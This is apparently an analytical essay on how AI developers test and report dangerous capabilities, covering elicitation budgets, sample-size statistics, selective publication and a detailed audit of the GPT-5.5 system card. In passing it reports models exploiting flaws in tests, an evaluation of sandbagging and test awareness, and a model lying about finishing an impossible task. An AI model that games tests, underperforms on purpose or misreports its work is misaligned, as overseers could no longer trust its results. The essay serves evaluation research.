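The Future of Life Institute praised some of Anthropic's elicitation, but it ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment as a whole in the July 2026 edition of its index, because of OpenAI's broader set of tests and its work with outside testers. A reader learns little from that ranking about elicitation in OpenAI's biology tests.

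OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is a clearer sign of change. In it, the company accepts the critics' main point, that a score held down by a poor harness or a small budget doesn't measure a model's ability. OpenAI now gives outside evaluators guidance on getting full performance from its models, and asks them to run at least one baseline in Codex, its coding agent. AISI reports that some organisations have begun to publish their limits on tokens, turns and time, though not yet consistently.

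### Matching the effort to the attacker

Some resistance to heavier elicitation comes from a worry that it exaggerates risk. A team of experts with a custom harness and 100 million tokens per attempt may get a model to do something that no real criminal would manage. OpenAI warns that tests with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. If developers treated every such result as a present danger, they would restrict models to prevent attacks that nobody could carry out.

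The usual answer is that testers should match their effort to the attacker they have in mind. AISI describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. The EU's Code of Practice likewise requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. Testers need only a modest budget and public tools to support a claim that a model gives little help to an untrained individual, but they need to do nearly everything the developer can to support the same claim about a state's hackers.

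Cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed, makes this comparison concrete. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and one in twenty succeeds, a success costs $200 on average, which a criminal gang could easily afford. If a success cost $10 million, the same 5 per cent success rate would be a concern only for the richest attackers.

AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first falls as the budget per attempt grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already failed. They suggest using the point where this cost is lowest as a guide to choosing a budget. That is sensible for predicting what an economical attacker would do, but a developer that stops at that budget may miss the model's ability to solve the hardest tasks, which it solves only late in a run.

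Attackers also differ in how quickly they learn whether an attempt worked. Someone breaking into a computer finds out quickly, so a hacking test that signals success to the model is fairly realistic. Someone trying to make a pathogen may wait weeks, and may not be able to tell what went wrong, so scores from a test with instant feedback could be too high for that threat.

Developers can also assume too weak an attacker. When AISI's experts tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, they used Codex to build a custom harness for the attack. An attacker may be able to get the same kind of help, or download someone else's harness, so a lack of programming skill is a less reliable barrier than it was. Prices also fall, so an attack that costs too much at release may be affordable a year later, while the model is still available. If the weights are public, the attack may be used long after the developer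 has withdrawn the model. For this reason, METR (2024) recommends adding a safety margin to the measured score to allow for later improvements by the developer or by people who have stolen the weights.

A developer that publishes the whole curve leaves much of this choice to the reader. The low end shows what someone with little money could do with that harness, and the high end what a well-funded group could do. A developer that publishes a single score should name the attacker it had in mind and the budget it allowed. Otherwise, a reader worried about a richer attacker will assume the score covers that attacker too, even though the developer never tested for one.

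## Counting samples and looking for missing results

Even after a serious attempt at elicitation, a model can get a reassuringly low score by luck. This is more likely when testers make few attempts, or make many and publish only some of them. Readers can calculate how much a score could vary by chance for a given number of attempts, but unpublished attempts are much harder to detect.

### What a run of failures rules out

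Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. To see which success rates such a run leaves open, find the rate at which it would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n straight failures, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is close to 3/n when n is large. At any success rate below the bound, n straight failures would happen more than 5 per cent of the time, so the test can't rule that rate out.

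Attackers can retry, so the success rate for a single attempt understates the danger. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives the pass@k formula described earlier. The table uses that formula to show an attacker's chance of at least one success in ten tries, assuming the highest single-attempt success rate consistent with a run of failures.

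| Failed attempts in the test | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of a success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

If the attacker makes as many attempts as the testers did, the figure in the last column is always 95 per cent. To get it below 5 per cent, the testers need nearly 60 times as many attempts as the attacker.

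These figures are the worst cases that the test leaves open, and the model's true success rate may be zero. They also account only for chance, not for faults in the test. If the harness garbles every answer, even a thousand failures are no evidence of what the model can do.

A developer can estimate pass@10 much better from 30 attempts than from ten. With ten attempts, the estimate for a task can only be 0 or 100 per cent. If one of 30 attempts succeeds, a third of all possible groups of ten contain that success, so the estimate is 33 per cent.

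### Why repeats are not new tasks

A hundred attempts could mean one attempt at each of 100 tasks or ten attempts at each of ten tasks. The difference matters because repeated attempts at the same task often have the same result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

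Suppose a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. Its average success rate is 50 per cent. Putting that average into the formula for pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, gives 99.9 per cent. But ten attempts at each task would solve only about two-thirds of them, because the model never solves the other third. Developers should therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

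The same pattern makes repeats a poor substitute for new tasks when estimating the average. With one attempt at each of 100 such tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points. With ten attempts at each of ten tasks, it is about 13 points, roughly what the testers would get from one attempt at each of 14 tasks. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and repeats don't reduce that.

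Repeating a task more times gives better evidence for a claim about that task, such as "the model cannot complete this simulated attack". To judge a claim about hacking ability in general, the reader needs to know how many different tasks the model attempted. METR makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, so it can estimate how much results vary between attempts at the same task and how much they vary between tasks.

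### The four trials in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported an average score of 0.2386 on four tasks from RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks on which METR and Anthropic got such different scores. A score of 0 matches the solution given to the model at the start, and 1 matches a human expert's. A critic pointed out that one task had only four trials, a very small sample given how much the scores varied between trials.

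These are graded scores, so the formula for straight failures doesn't apply. For roughly bell-shaped results, the usual 95 per cent interval from four trials extends about 1.6 standard deviations either side of the average. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the interval around that task's average of 0.24 would run from below zero to about 0.7, which is far too wide to justify four decimal places.

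Anthropic's chart also leaves out some results. It shows interquartile ranges (the middle half of the scores) for "non-failing trials", so readers can't see how many trials failed or how well the best ones did. The best trials matter most for a claim that a model can't do research.

The small sample probably didn't change Anthropic's conclusion that the model was well below human level on these tasks. METR's much higher score for an older model is a bigger problem, because it means Anthropic's set-up probably produced too low a score, and more trials would not have corrected that.

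Sample size mattered more in another test in the same system card, in which the model had to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic would rule out a dangerous level of software engineering ability only if fewer than 20 per cent of trials met its standard. Four of 30 did, or 13 per cent, which Anthropic described as "below our threshold but close to it". But a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would succeed in four or fewer of 30 trials about 26 per cent of the time. The upper bound on the model's true rate is about 28 per cent, so 30 trials weren't enough to show that it was below the threshold. At the same success rate, 16 successes in 120 trials would have put the upper bound below 20 per cent.

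Anthropic also combined samples of different sizes in its hacking results. It reported that the model solved 4 of 13 medium-difficulty challenges "between pass@5 and pass@30". The model had 30 attempts at most challenges, but only five at each of three large simulated networks, one of which it never broke. Five failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 45 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for 30 failures. Anthropic may have made fewer attempts because long network attacks cost more to run, but it named such networks among its key indicators of catastrophic risk, so a failure there needed stronger evidence.

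### Choosing which run to publish

Suppose a model's true pass rate is 20 per cent on a test of 50 items, and the developer has promised to raise the alarm at 15 per cent or more. A run stays below the threshold if the model passes seven items or fewer. If each item has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, this happens in 19 per cent of runs. The chance that at least one of ten independent runs falls below the threshold is

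1 − (1 − 0.19)^10 ≈ 0.88.

A developer that keeps rerunning the test until it gets a reassuring score needs about five runs on average. If it publishes only the last run, everything it reports about that run, including the checkpoint, prompts and score, can be true and match the log, but readers can't tell that there were other runs.

If the true pass rate were 20 per cent and the developer published the average of all ten runs, that average would fall below the 15 per cent threshold less than 1 per cent of the time. Readers can also ask that the whole confidence interval, not just the score, lie below the threshold. The chosen run, with seven passes in 50, would not meet this requirement because its upper bound is about 25 per cent. To meet it, the model would have to pass no more than three items, and the chance that at least one of ten runs does so is only about 6 per cent. This makes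 it much harder to get a passing result by selecting the best run, though a developer willing to make hundreds of runs could still succeed.

The example assumes that the model's result on each item varies by chance. If the model always passes the same ten items and fails the other 40, every run scores 20 per cent and the developer gains nothing by repeating the test. To get a different score, the developer would have to change something, such as the prompt, the harness or the checkpoint. Those changes can move the score further than chance does, and a developer can more easily describe them as ordinary development.

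Selection can also affect which model a developer releases. Anthropic ran the same alignment tests on many snapshots of Claude 4 and used the results to guide training. In response to the Claude 4 system card, nostalgebraist, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, objected that the released model could therefore be a "lucky roll" that passed those tests but would fail similar ones. Every published score could be correct and still make the model look better behaved than it is.

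Some of the card's co-authors replied that this didn't describe their process. One wrote that Anthropic stopped when it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch, and that when it had used one test heavily in training, it gave more weight to others. The same co-author acknowledged that Anthropic had not saved any tests for the end. The reply makes the crudest version of the objection unlikely, but a test that nobody had used during development would have been better evidence.

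### Ways to leave results out

A developer can lower or hide a worrying result in several ways without inventing a number:

- It can drop an evaluation, or replace it with one on which the model does worse.
- It can discard individual runs, for example by classing successful ones as faulty.
- It can remove refused questions from the results, which hides how much of the test the model never attempted.
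- It can change the scoring, by giving the average instead of the best attempt or by requiring a complete solution where partial success used to count.
- It can try several checkpoints, prompts or harnesses and publish the results for only one.

Developers can have legitimate reasons for leaving out results. An old test may have become too easy, or a server may have crashed. The reader needs to know what the developer left out, how much, and why. For refusals, McCaslin and colleagues recommend stating the number of items affected, and OpenAI's playbook calls for the number of compromised samples.

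Even the result of a single trial can depend on how it is scored. In one of Anthropic's tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model had to speed up a program that trains AI models. In one trial, it made the program more than seven times faster, while the expert's reference solution was about four times faster. It then broke its own code and finished with a slower program than it had started with. Anthropic plotted the best speed reached in each trial, but if it had plotted the final speed, this trial would have looked like a failure.

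McCaslin and colleagues warn that companies in other industries have concealed unwelcome evidence, citing the drug company Merck, which for years obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. They describe selective reporting in general AI benchmarks and say that similar concerns could arise in safety testing. These concerns are a reason to check for missing results, but they aren't evidence that any developer has hidden a failed danger test.

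### Telling repairs from selection

Testers have to discard some runs. METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR finalizes the scores.

Discarding a run is honest debugging as long as the reason would apply equally to a high score and a low one. METR's checks can raise a score, by finding that the model ran out of tokens, or lower it, by finding that the model cheated. A developer that investigates only surprisingly high scores will find only the errors that made the model look too capable, so its final result will be too low even though each correction may be right.

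Discarding crashed runs can distort a score even when nobody looks at the results first. The software has more time to crash during a long, nearly successful attack than during an attempt the model abandons after two minutes, so removing every crash could remove more potential successes than failures. The developer should rerun the crashed runs, or at least publish how many there were.

A developer can defend skipping a test more easily if it set the rule for doing so in advance. Anthropic didn't run its hardest hacking challenges on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it gave two conditions that would have triggered them. The first was success on medium-difficulty challenges in network attacks, attacks on remote software and at least one other category. The published results show no medium-level successes in either of the two named categories, so readers can confirm that the model didn't meet this condition.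 The second was an expert judgement that the model greatly increased what unskilled attackers could do, which readers can't check. A plan registered before testing would show that the developer hadn't written the rule afterwards.

Cheating is the hardest case, because testers can reasonably score it in several ways. Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, passes three by exploiting flaws in the tests, and fails three. Its score is 70 per cent if the testers accept the exploits, 40 per cent if they count them as failures, and 57 per cent if they leave those tasks out.

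METR disclosed a scoring choice that cut GPT-5.4's time horizon from roughly 13 hours to about 6. The cut made the model look less capable, which is also what a developer hiding a danger would want, but publishing both figures lets readers see how much the result depends on that choice. OpenAI recommends that evaluators also show which successes they disqualified and why, so that others can disagree.

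The choice had an even larger effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and published three estimates from the same data.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
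| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The interval is so wide because leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the general trend in AI progress.

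Counting cheating as failure is sensible when the aim is to measure honest work. It is less cautious when a developer wants to show that a model lacks an ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. It is best to close the loophole and run the task again. If that isn't possible, the developer should publish the score under each way of counting the cheating and base its safety argument on the highest plausible score.

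Unlike METR, Anthropic left affected trials out of its final scores altogether, according to *Section 2* (2026), an unofficial summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Two organisations could therefore run identical tests, see identical behaviour and report different results without either hiding anything.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented study of selective publication in AI testing is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). It examined Chatbot Arena, the LMArena leaderboard on which Meta promoted its special version of Llama 4, using two million comparisons that covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The study found that LMArena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model under assumed names, then publish a score for only the one they preferred.

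To count these versions, the researchers collected a random sample of comparisons between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their own identity. They found 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when LMArena's separate leaderboard for questions about images was included. The true numbers could be higher because the sample covered only part of the traffic.

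The researchers then tested how much a company could gain by submitting more than once. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. But a company that could withdraw the lower score would have ranked above those four models through luck. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

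Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many versions, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in their summary of the results, but about 50 points for 20 in the fuller account. Chance alone would produce less than either. With the margin of error in the Aya experiment, the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points above their true level on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points. Larger gains require versions that really differ in how much voters like them. A company that picks the best of such versions has partly found a better model for the leaderboard, but it has also chosen one that suits this particular test.

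The study has two other weaknesses. The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they showed that Meta was able to choose the best score but not how much it gained by doing so. Many of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few comparisons. The experiment with identical copies is persuasive despite the conflict of interest because its result follows from ordinary sampling error.

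Singh and colleagues acknowledge that private testing is also useful, because it lets people try models still in development and keeps a model anonymous before its release. They recommend keeping it but limiting each provider to a few versions at a time, such as three, and publishing every score permanently. Publishing every score would deal with the selection problem even without the limit.

Evidence from inside Meta points to another kind of selection. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. The reported results would then combine high scores that no single model had achieved.

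In a danger test, developers have an incentive to report low scores instead of high ones, and reporting only the lowest of ten scores is as misleading as reporting only the highest. Outsiders are more likely to catch an inflated leaderboard score, because customers may notice that the model falls short of it. If a model is more capable than its danger tests indicated, this may not become apparent until someone misuses it.

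### Traces that outsiders can find

Comparing successive system cards is the easiest way to spot a missing evaluation. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine AI providers publish safety comparisons between releases, which give readers a list of tests to look for in the next release.

Several tests disappeared from the headings of Anthropic's system cards during 2025. The RE-Bench tasks had a section in the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not in the one for Claude 4, three months later. The Claude 4 card still had headings for the duplicate-removal test, a set of questions about bioweapons and a trial with human participants, but the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September did not. This doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding bad results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come close to the threshold on the duplicate-removal test, so newer models may have become too good for that test to rule anything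 out. But that would be worth telling readers, because one piece of reassuring evidence would no longer apply.

Developers sometimes keep a test but stop reporting the score. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had broken into two of its three large simulated networks. For Opus 4, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the company reported only "generally higher performance" on all three. Readers can't tell from this whether Opus 4 broke into the third network.

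A developer can also leave out a warning it gave about an earlier model. Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so well on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, that the test could no longer validly rule out danger. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic didn't repeat this warning for Claude 4 and said only that its models were below the threshold.

Developers can also drop promises to run tests. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that the companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 64 per cent of important changes. The figure falls to 30 per cent if vague mentions count. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu relied on AI models for much of the coding and checking, and the study covers frameworks rather than test results. Still, it suggests that readers should compare the versions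 themselves instead of trusting a developer's summary of what changed.

Readers can also find missing results by checking the denominator, the number of tasks a score is out of. Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, has 40 items. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of the 34 it tested, then used only 30 in a chart of success over repeated attempts. If the model had also solved all six untested challenges, its score would have been 21 out of 40, or 53 per cent instead of 44. Anthropic said it had implemented only a subset and that its safety case didn't depend on this test, so the gap matters little here. The same calculation would be more useful for a test that a developer does rely on.

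A change in denominators can also make a comparison unreliable. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two easy and two medium network challenges, but Opus 4 on one easy and three medium ones. It may have changed a difficulty rating or replaced a challenge. Either way, readers can't safely compare the two models' success rates at each difficulty level.

Some numbers can confirm a developer's account. Anthropic had planned to average ten runs on 42 software problems, but reported an average of 9.65 problems solved over 20 attempts. That average is impossible over ten runs, because the total would be 96.5 problems, but possible over 20, where the total is 193. The average fits the reported number of attempts, although Anthropic could have made other attempts that it didn't report. For its hacking challenges, the results for each category also add up to the reported totals of 13 of 23 easy tasks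 and 4 of 13 medium ones.

An outside tester's result can expose a problem when it conflicts with the developer's, as METR's did on RE-Bench. Reuel and colleagues found that many such disagreements show up only when someone collects results from several sources. In their collection, the rate of reporting by developers alone was 0.8 per cent for safety benchmarks but 15.1 per cent for benchmarks in which models act over many steps. Readers therefore have fewer outside results to compare on some of the tests where the harness and budget matter most.

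The absence of a conflict is weaker evidence. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. METR's public list of time horizons is also incomplete. METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure, and it has skipped some major models because of limited capacity.

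Open corrections are a good sign because they show that a developer or tester is willing to revise a published result. xAI corrected an earlier reporting error in its model card for Grok 4.1, and METR announced in March 2026 that it had fixed a statistical mistake affecting its time horizons. A reader can compare the old and new figures and judge whether the explanation accounts for the difference.

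None of these checks can reveal a test that a developer ran once and never mentioned. The EU's demand for all relevant results would cover such a test, but the regulator would still need a registered plan, an internal log or a witness to learn about it.

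## A worked check of the GPT-5.5 safety report

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April. GPT-5.5 makes a better worked example than newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and the three covered by OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), because several outside bodies published their own tests of it.

OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High for both biological and cyber risk, so weak testing matters most where the company relies on a failure. This check covers three claims:

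- **Protein binding.** GPT-5.5 has "minimal capability" to tell proteins that bind to a target from very similar ones that don't.
- **Cyber ranges.** GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks and failed one, which involved forging a trusted certificate.
- **Exploit search.** GPT-5.5 produced no working exploit of critical severity against widely used, well-defended software. OpenAI relies on this result to place the model below its Critical level for cyber.

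The table grades what OpenAI disclosed about each test. Its rows follow STREAM's criteria on test conduct, with one added for omissions.

| Item | Protein binding | Cyber ranges | Exploit search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Vague: "GPT-5.5" | Vague: "GPT-5.5" | Vague: "GPT-5.5" |
| Safeguards | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Elicitation: tools and harness | Specified: predicted 3D structures, a computer and a browser | Vague: "scaffolding and prompting where relevant" | Vague: source code and a harness for "many parallel lines of investigation" |
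| Elicitation: budget | Absent | Absent | Vague: "high test-time-compute" |
| Attempts | Specified: pass@4 | Specified: 16 for each scenario | Absent |
| Omissions | Absent | Absent | Vague: no exploits "in standard configurations" |

Only three of the 18 entries are specified, and none of those is for the exploit search, the test that OpenAI's Critical rating depends on most.

### Version and safeguards

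OpenAI mentions "final checkpoints" only for its tests of AI self-improvement. It identifies the model in its own biology and cyber tests by product name, which could refer to any late snapshot.

The choice of snapshot can matter a lot. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack described earlier, in six of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported the model's earlier result as three of ten. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range that no model had finished.

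OpenAI reports scores for its multiple-choice test of practical know-how both with and without refusals counted as correct, as it later did for Astra. It doesn't do this for the protein-binding test, or say whether it ran that test on a helpful-only version of the model.

### A score below chance

In each protein-binding problem, the model gets five candidates, exactly one of which binds. OpenAI reports a pass@4 of 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, where the level of concern is 50 per cent.

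Someone who picked one candidate at random would do far better, with a 20 per cent chance of being right on each try and a 59 per cent chance of being right at least once in four independent tries, which is above OpenAI's level of concern. This comparison is too harsh, because the model didn't know that only one candidate binds. But even someone who chose at random among all 31 possible combinations of candidates would have about a 12 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four tries.

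A score this far below chance suggests that something besides a lack of knowledge lowered it. GPT-5.5 may have named several candidates each time, since all five had high confidence scores from a protein-prediction program. It may also have refused, or answered in a form the scoring program rejected. OpenAI doesn't explain how it scored the answers.

The older GPT-5.4 scored 3.46 per cent. If OpenAI set one problem for each of the 492 binding sites in its dataset, GPT-5.4 got 17 right and GPT-5.5 got two. That drop is probably too large to be chance, and it's odd because the newer model did slightly better on OpenAI's general biochemistry test. "Minimal capability" may still be right, because a model that calls every candidate a binder can't tell them apart. But OpenAI would need to publish the wrong answers, or at least break them down by type, before a reader could rely on the figure.

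### Elicitation and the effect of compaction

OpenAI says in general terms that it tried a variety of elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", which would be true of almost any test. More usefully, it adds that its results are a lower bound and that longer runs or different harnesses might bring out more capability.

GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with extra computing in parallel. On the 60-question test of practical know-how, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80 per cent, while Pro scored 81.67 per cent, one question above it. OpenAI discloses this in the text but leaves Pro off the chart.

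Five weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's cyber ranges when the harness condenses earlier steps, a method called compaction. The card's account of the ranges doesn't mention compaction. If OpenAI tested without it, the failed scenario may reflect the harness more than the model.

OpenAI's scoring of the ranges would hide most of the effect. A scenario counts as a pass if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 trials, so 14 passes could mean anywhere from 14 to 224 successes in 240 trials. A change in the harness could multiply the number of successes without changing the published pass rate. The two measures differed widely in Irregular's tests, where GPT-5.5 solved seven of 11 long cyber challenges at least once but had an average success rate of 26 per cent.

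Compaction probably matters even more in the exploit search, where GPT-5.5 worked for days at a time. It needed some way to carry earlier findings forward, but OpenAI doesn't describe what it used. OpenAI also says that people or software "supervised and redirected" some of these campaigns. GPT-5.5's failure is more reassuring because it had this help, though readers can't tell how much it had.

### Attempts and omissions

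Sixteen straight failures on the certificate scenario are consistent with a success rate of up to 17 per cent. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 16 trials about 19 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 failed a firewall scenario that the older GPT-5.3-Codex had passed, so a "fail" in this test is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill.

For the exploit search, OpenAI gives neither the number of software projects nor the number of runs, so a reader can't calculate a bound. The phrase "in standard configurations" also doesn't rule out successes against software with unusual settings. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether there were any, though it may have had a good reason to exclude them, since its Critical level concerns hardened, real-world systems.

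OpenAI reports its omissions better for CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges and said it left out the other six because of problems moving the test to its own systems. An auditor could check both the number and the reason.

One threshold needs a clearer definition. OpenAI decided in advance to investigate further if biochemistry scores rose 30 per cent over GPT-5.4, which could mean a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. GPT-5.4 scored 30.97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 32.32, a small gain on either measure. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26, a gain of 8 percentage points, or 27 per cent in relative terms. OpenAI counts in percentage points, so a model would have to roughly double GPT-5.4's score to trigger an investigation.

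### What the outside testers found

| | SecureBio | AISI | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Biology filters off, but the model could still refuse | Included a checkpoint with reduced refusals | Included the model's written reasoning |
| Time | 2 to 9 April | Not given in OpenAI's summary | Not given in OpenAI's summary |
| Version | Two pre-release checkpoints, slightly different from the released model | "Representative launch checkpoint" | "Representative checkpoint of the final model" |
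| Main result | Scored above every expert on a virology test | Completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, later reported as two and then three | 99.6 per cent correct despite an incentive to fail |
| OpenAI's process claims | Leaves them untouched | Supports the statement that scores are lower bounds, and leaves the rest untouched | Supports the assumption that the model wasn't sandbagging, but only weakly |

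None of the three refutes a claim about how OpenAI tested GPT-5.5. Their results come from their own tests, so those results are evidence about the model and only rarely about OpenAI's testing.

SecureBio gives more detail about its question-and-answer tests than OpenAI does about most of its own. It ran each test at least ten times at a very high reasoning setting and reports refusal rates between zero and 4.9 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning the two checkpoints.

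SecureBio's protein-design tasks come closest to OpenAI's protein-binding test, and in one of them the model must choose the best variants from a set of eight. But the model refused so often across these tasks that SecureBio could conclude little. Its refusals were also hard to count, because in one task the model made a refusal statement in every run but still earned some credit by suggesting a "safer" alternative that met part of the original goal. A developer that scores every refusal as zero would therefore understate how much help such a model provides.

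SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model but seems not to have published the results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts Sol at 68 per cent on a test of rare expert knowledge, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies roughly 59 per cent for GPT-5.5, whereas its pre-release checkpoint scored 53.2 per cent. The difference could come from the checkpoint, the harness or the treatment of refusals, and SecureBio doesn't explain it in its summary.

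Readers can also check OpenAI's summary against SecureBio's separate report. OpenAI originally wrote that the tested checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model. The current card describes their behaviour as consistent with earlier models such as GPT-5.4, which matches SecureBio's account. OpenAI's note about updates to the card mentions only added information on API safeguards, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to notice the change.

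AISI's results are most relevant to the cyber claims. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had a pass@5 of 90.5 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. These percentages are consistent with 19 and 15 tasks solved out of 21, and with so few tasks the margins of error overlap. As in AISI's study of token budgets, scores were still rising when the testers reached their limits.

OpenAI's card says GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Axios reported two successes in early May, and AISI now reports three. AISI attributes Mythos Preview's improvement to a newer checkpoint but doesn't explain GPT-5.5's higher count. Chance could explain it if AISI ran new attempts. A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time would complete at most one run in ten about 38 per cent of the time, and three or more about 32 per cent of the time. Even three successes don't contradict OpenAI's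 rating, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the Critical level concerns hardened targets.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested a launch checkpoint and a version with reduced refusals. It found no broad increase in dangerous biological capability over a helpful-only version of GPT-5. This is some evidence that refusals weren't hiding a large increase in that capability, but OpenAI's summary includes no scores.

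Apollo's work is relevant to whether any of the low scores can be trusted. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* has only a short entry on GPT-5.5, so the figures come from OpenAI's card. In the sandbagging test described earlier, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly despite an incentive to score below 50 per cent. That score is harder to interpret because 52 per cent of those samples showed signs of test awareness, compared with 0 per cent of the comparison samples. In some samples, the model identified the exercise as a sandbagging test.

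The answers were still correct, so the 99.6 per cent measures what the model can do. Its motive is less certain, because a model that recognises a test of its honesty may answer honestly for that reason. The figures reduce this doubt somewhat. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48 per cent of samples without clear signs of suspicion, the model got at least 99 per cent of those right. However, it could have been suspicious without writing that down, and Apollo's questions were different from OpenAI's biology and cyber tests.

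Apollo also found that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, up from 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. This supports OpenAI's decision to require independent proof of each exploit instead of relying on the model's own report.

### What public material leaves unanswered

A reader would need OpenAI's internal records, or new disclosures from the company, to answer these questions:

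1. Which checkpoint did OpenAI use for each of its own biology and cyber tests, and what training followed?
2. Which safeguards were active in the three tests in the first table, and how often did the model refuse?
3. How did OpenAI score protein-binding answers that named several candidates, and why did GPT-5.5 do worse than GPT-5.4?
4. How many projects, runs and tokens went into the exploit search, and how much outside direction did the model get?
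5. Did GPT-5.5 produce any critical exploits outside "standard configurations"?
6. Which harness did OpenAI use for each cyber test, and in how many of the 16 trials did the model succeed in each range scenario?
7. Which prompts, harnesses and runs did OpenAI try and leave out of the card?
8. How did the checkpoints that OpenAI called "representative" differ from the released model?
9. How often did GPT-5.5 show signs of suspecting a test during OpenAI's own biology and cyber evaluations?

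## What European Union law makes developers tell the regulator

OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, and so promised to tell the AI Office much of what is missing from its GPT-5.5 system card. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The public doesn't see what developers send to the office, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand further records and fine a company that misleads it.

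### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models on the EU market. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't specify how many runs to make or which checkpoint to test.

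The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55, a developer can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. Following such a standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. The Code carries less legal weight, since under its own terms adherence isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

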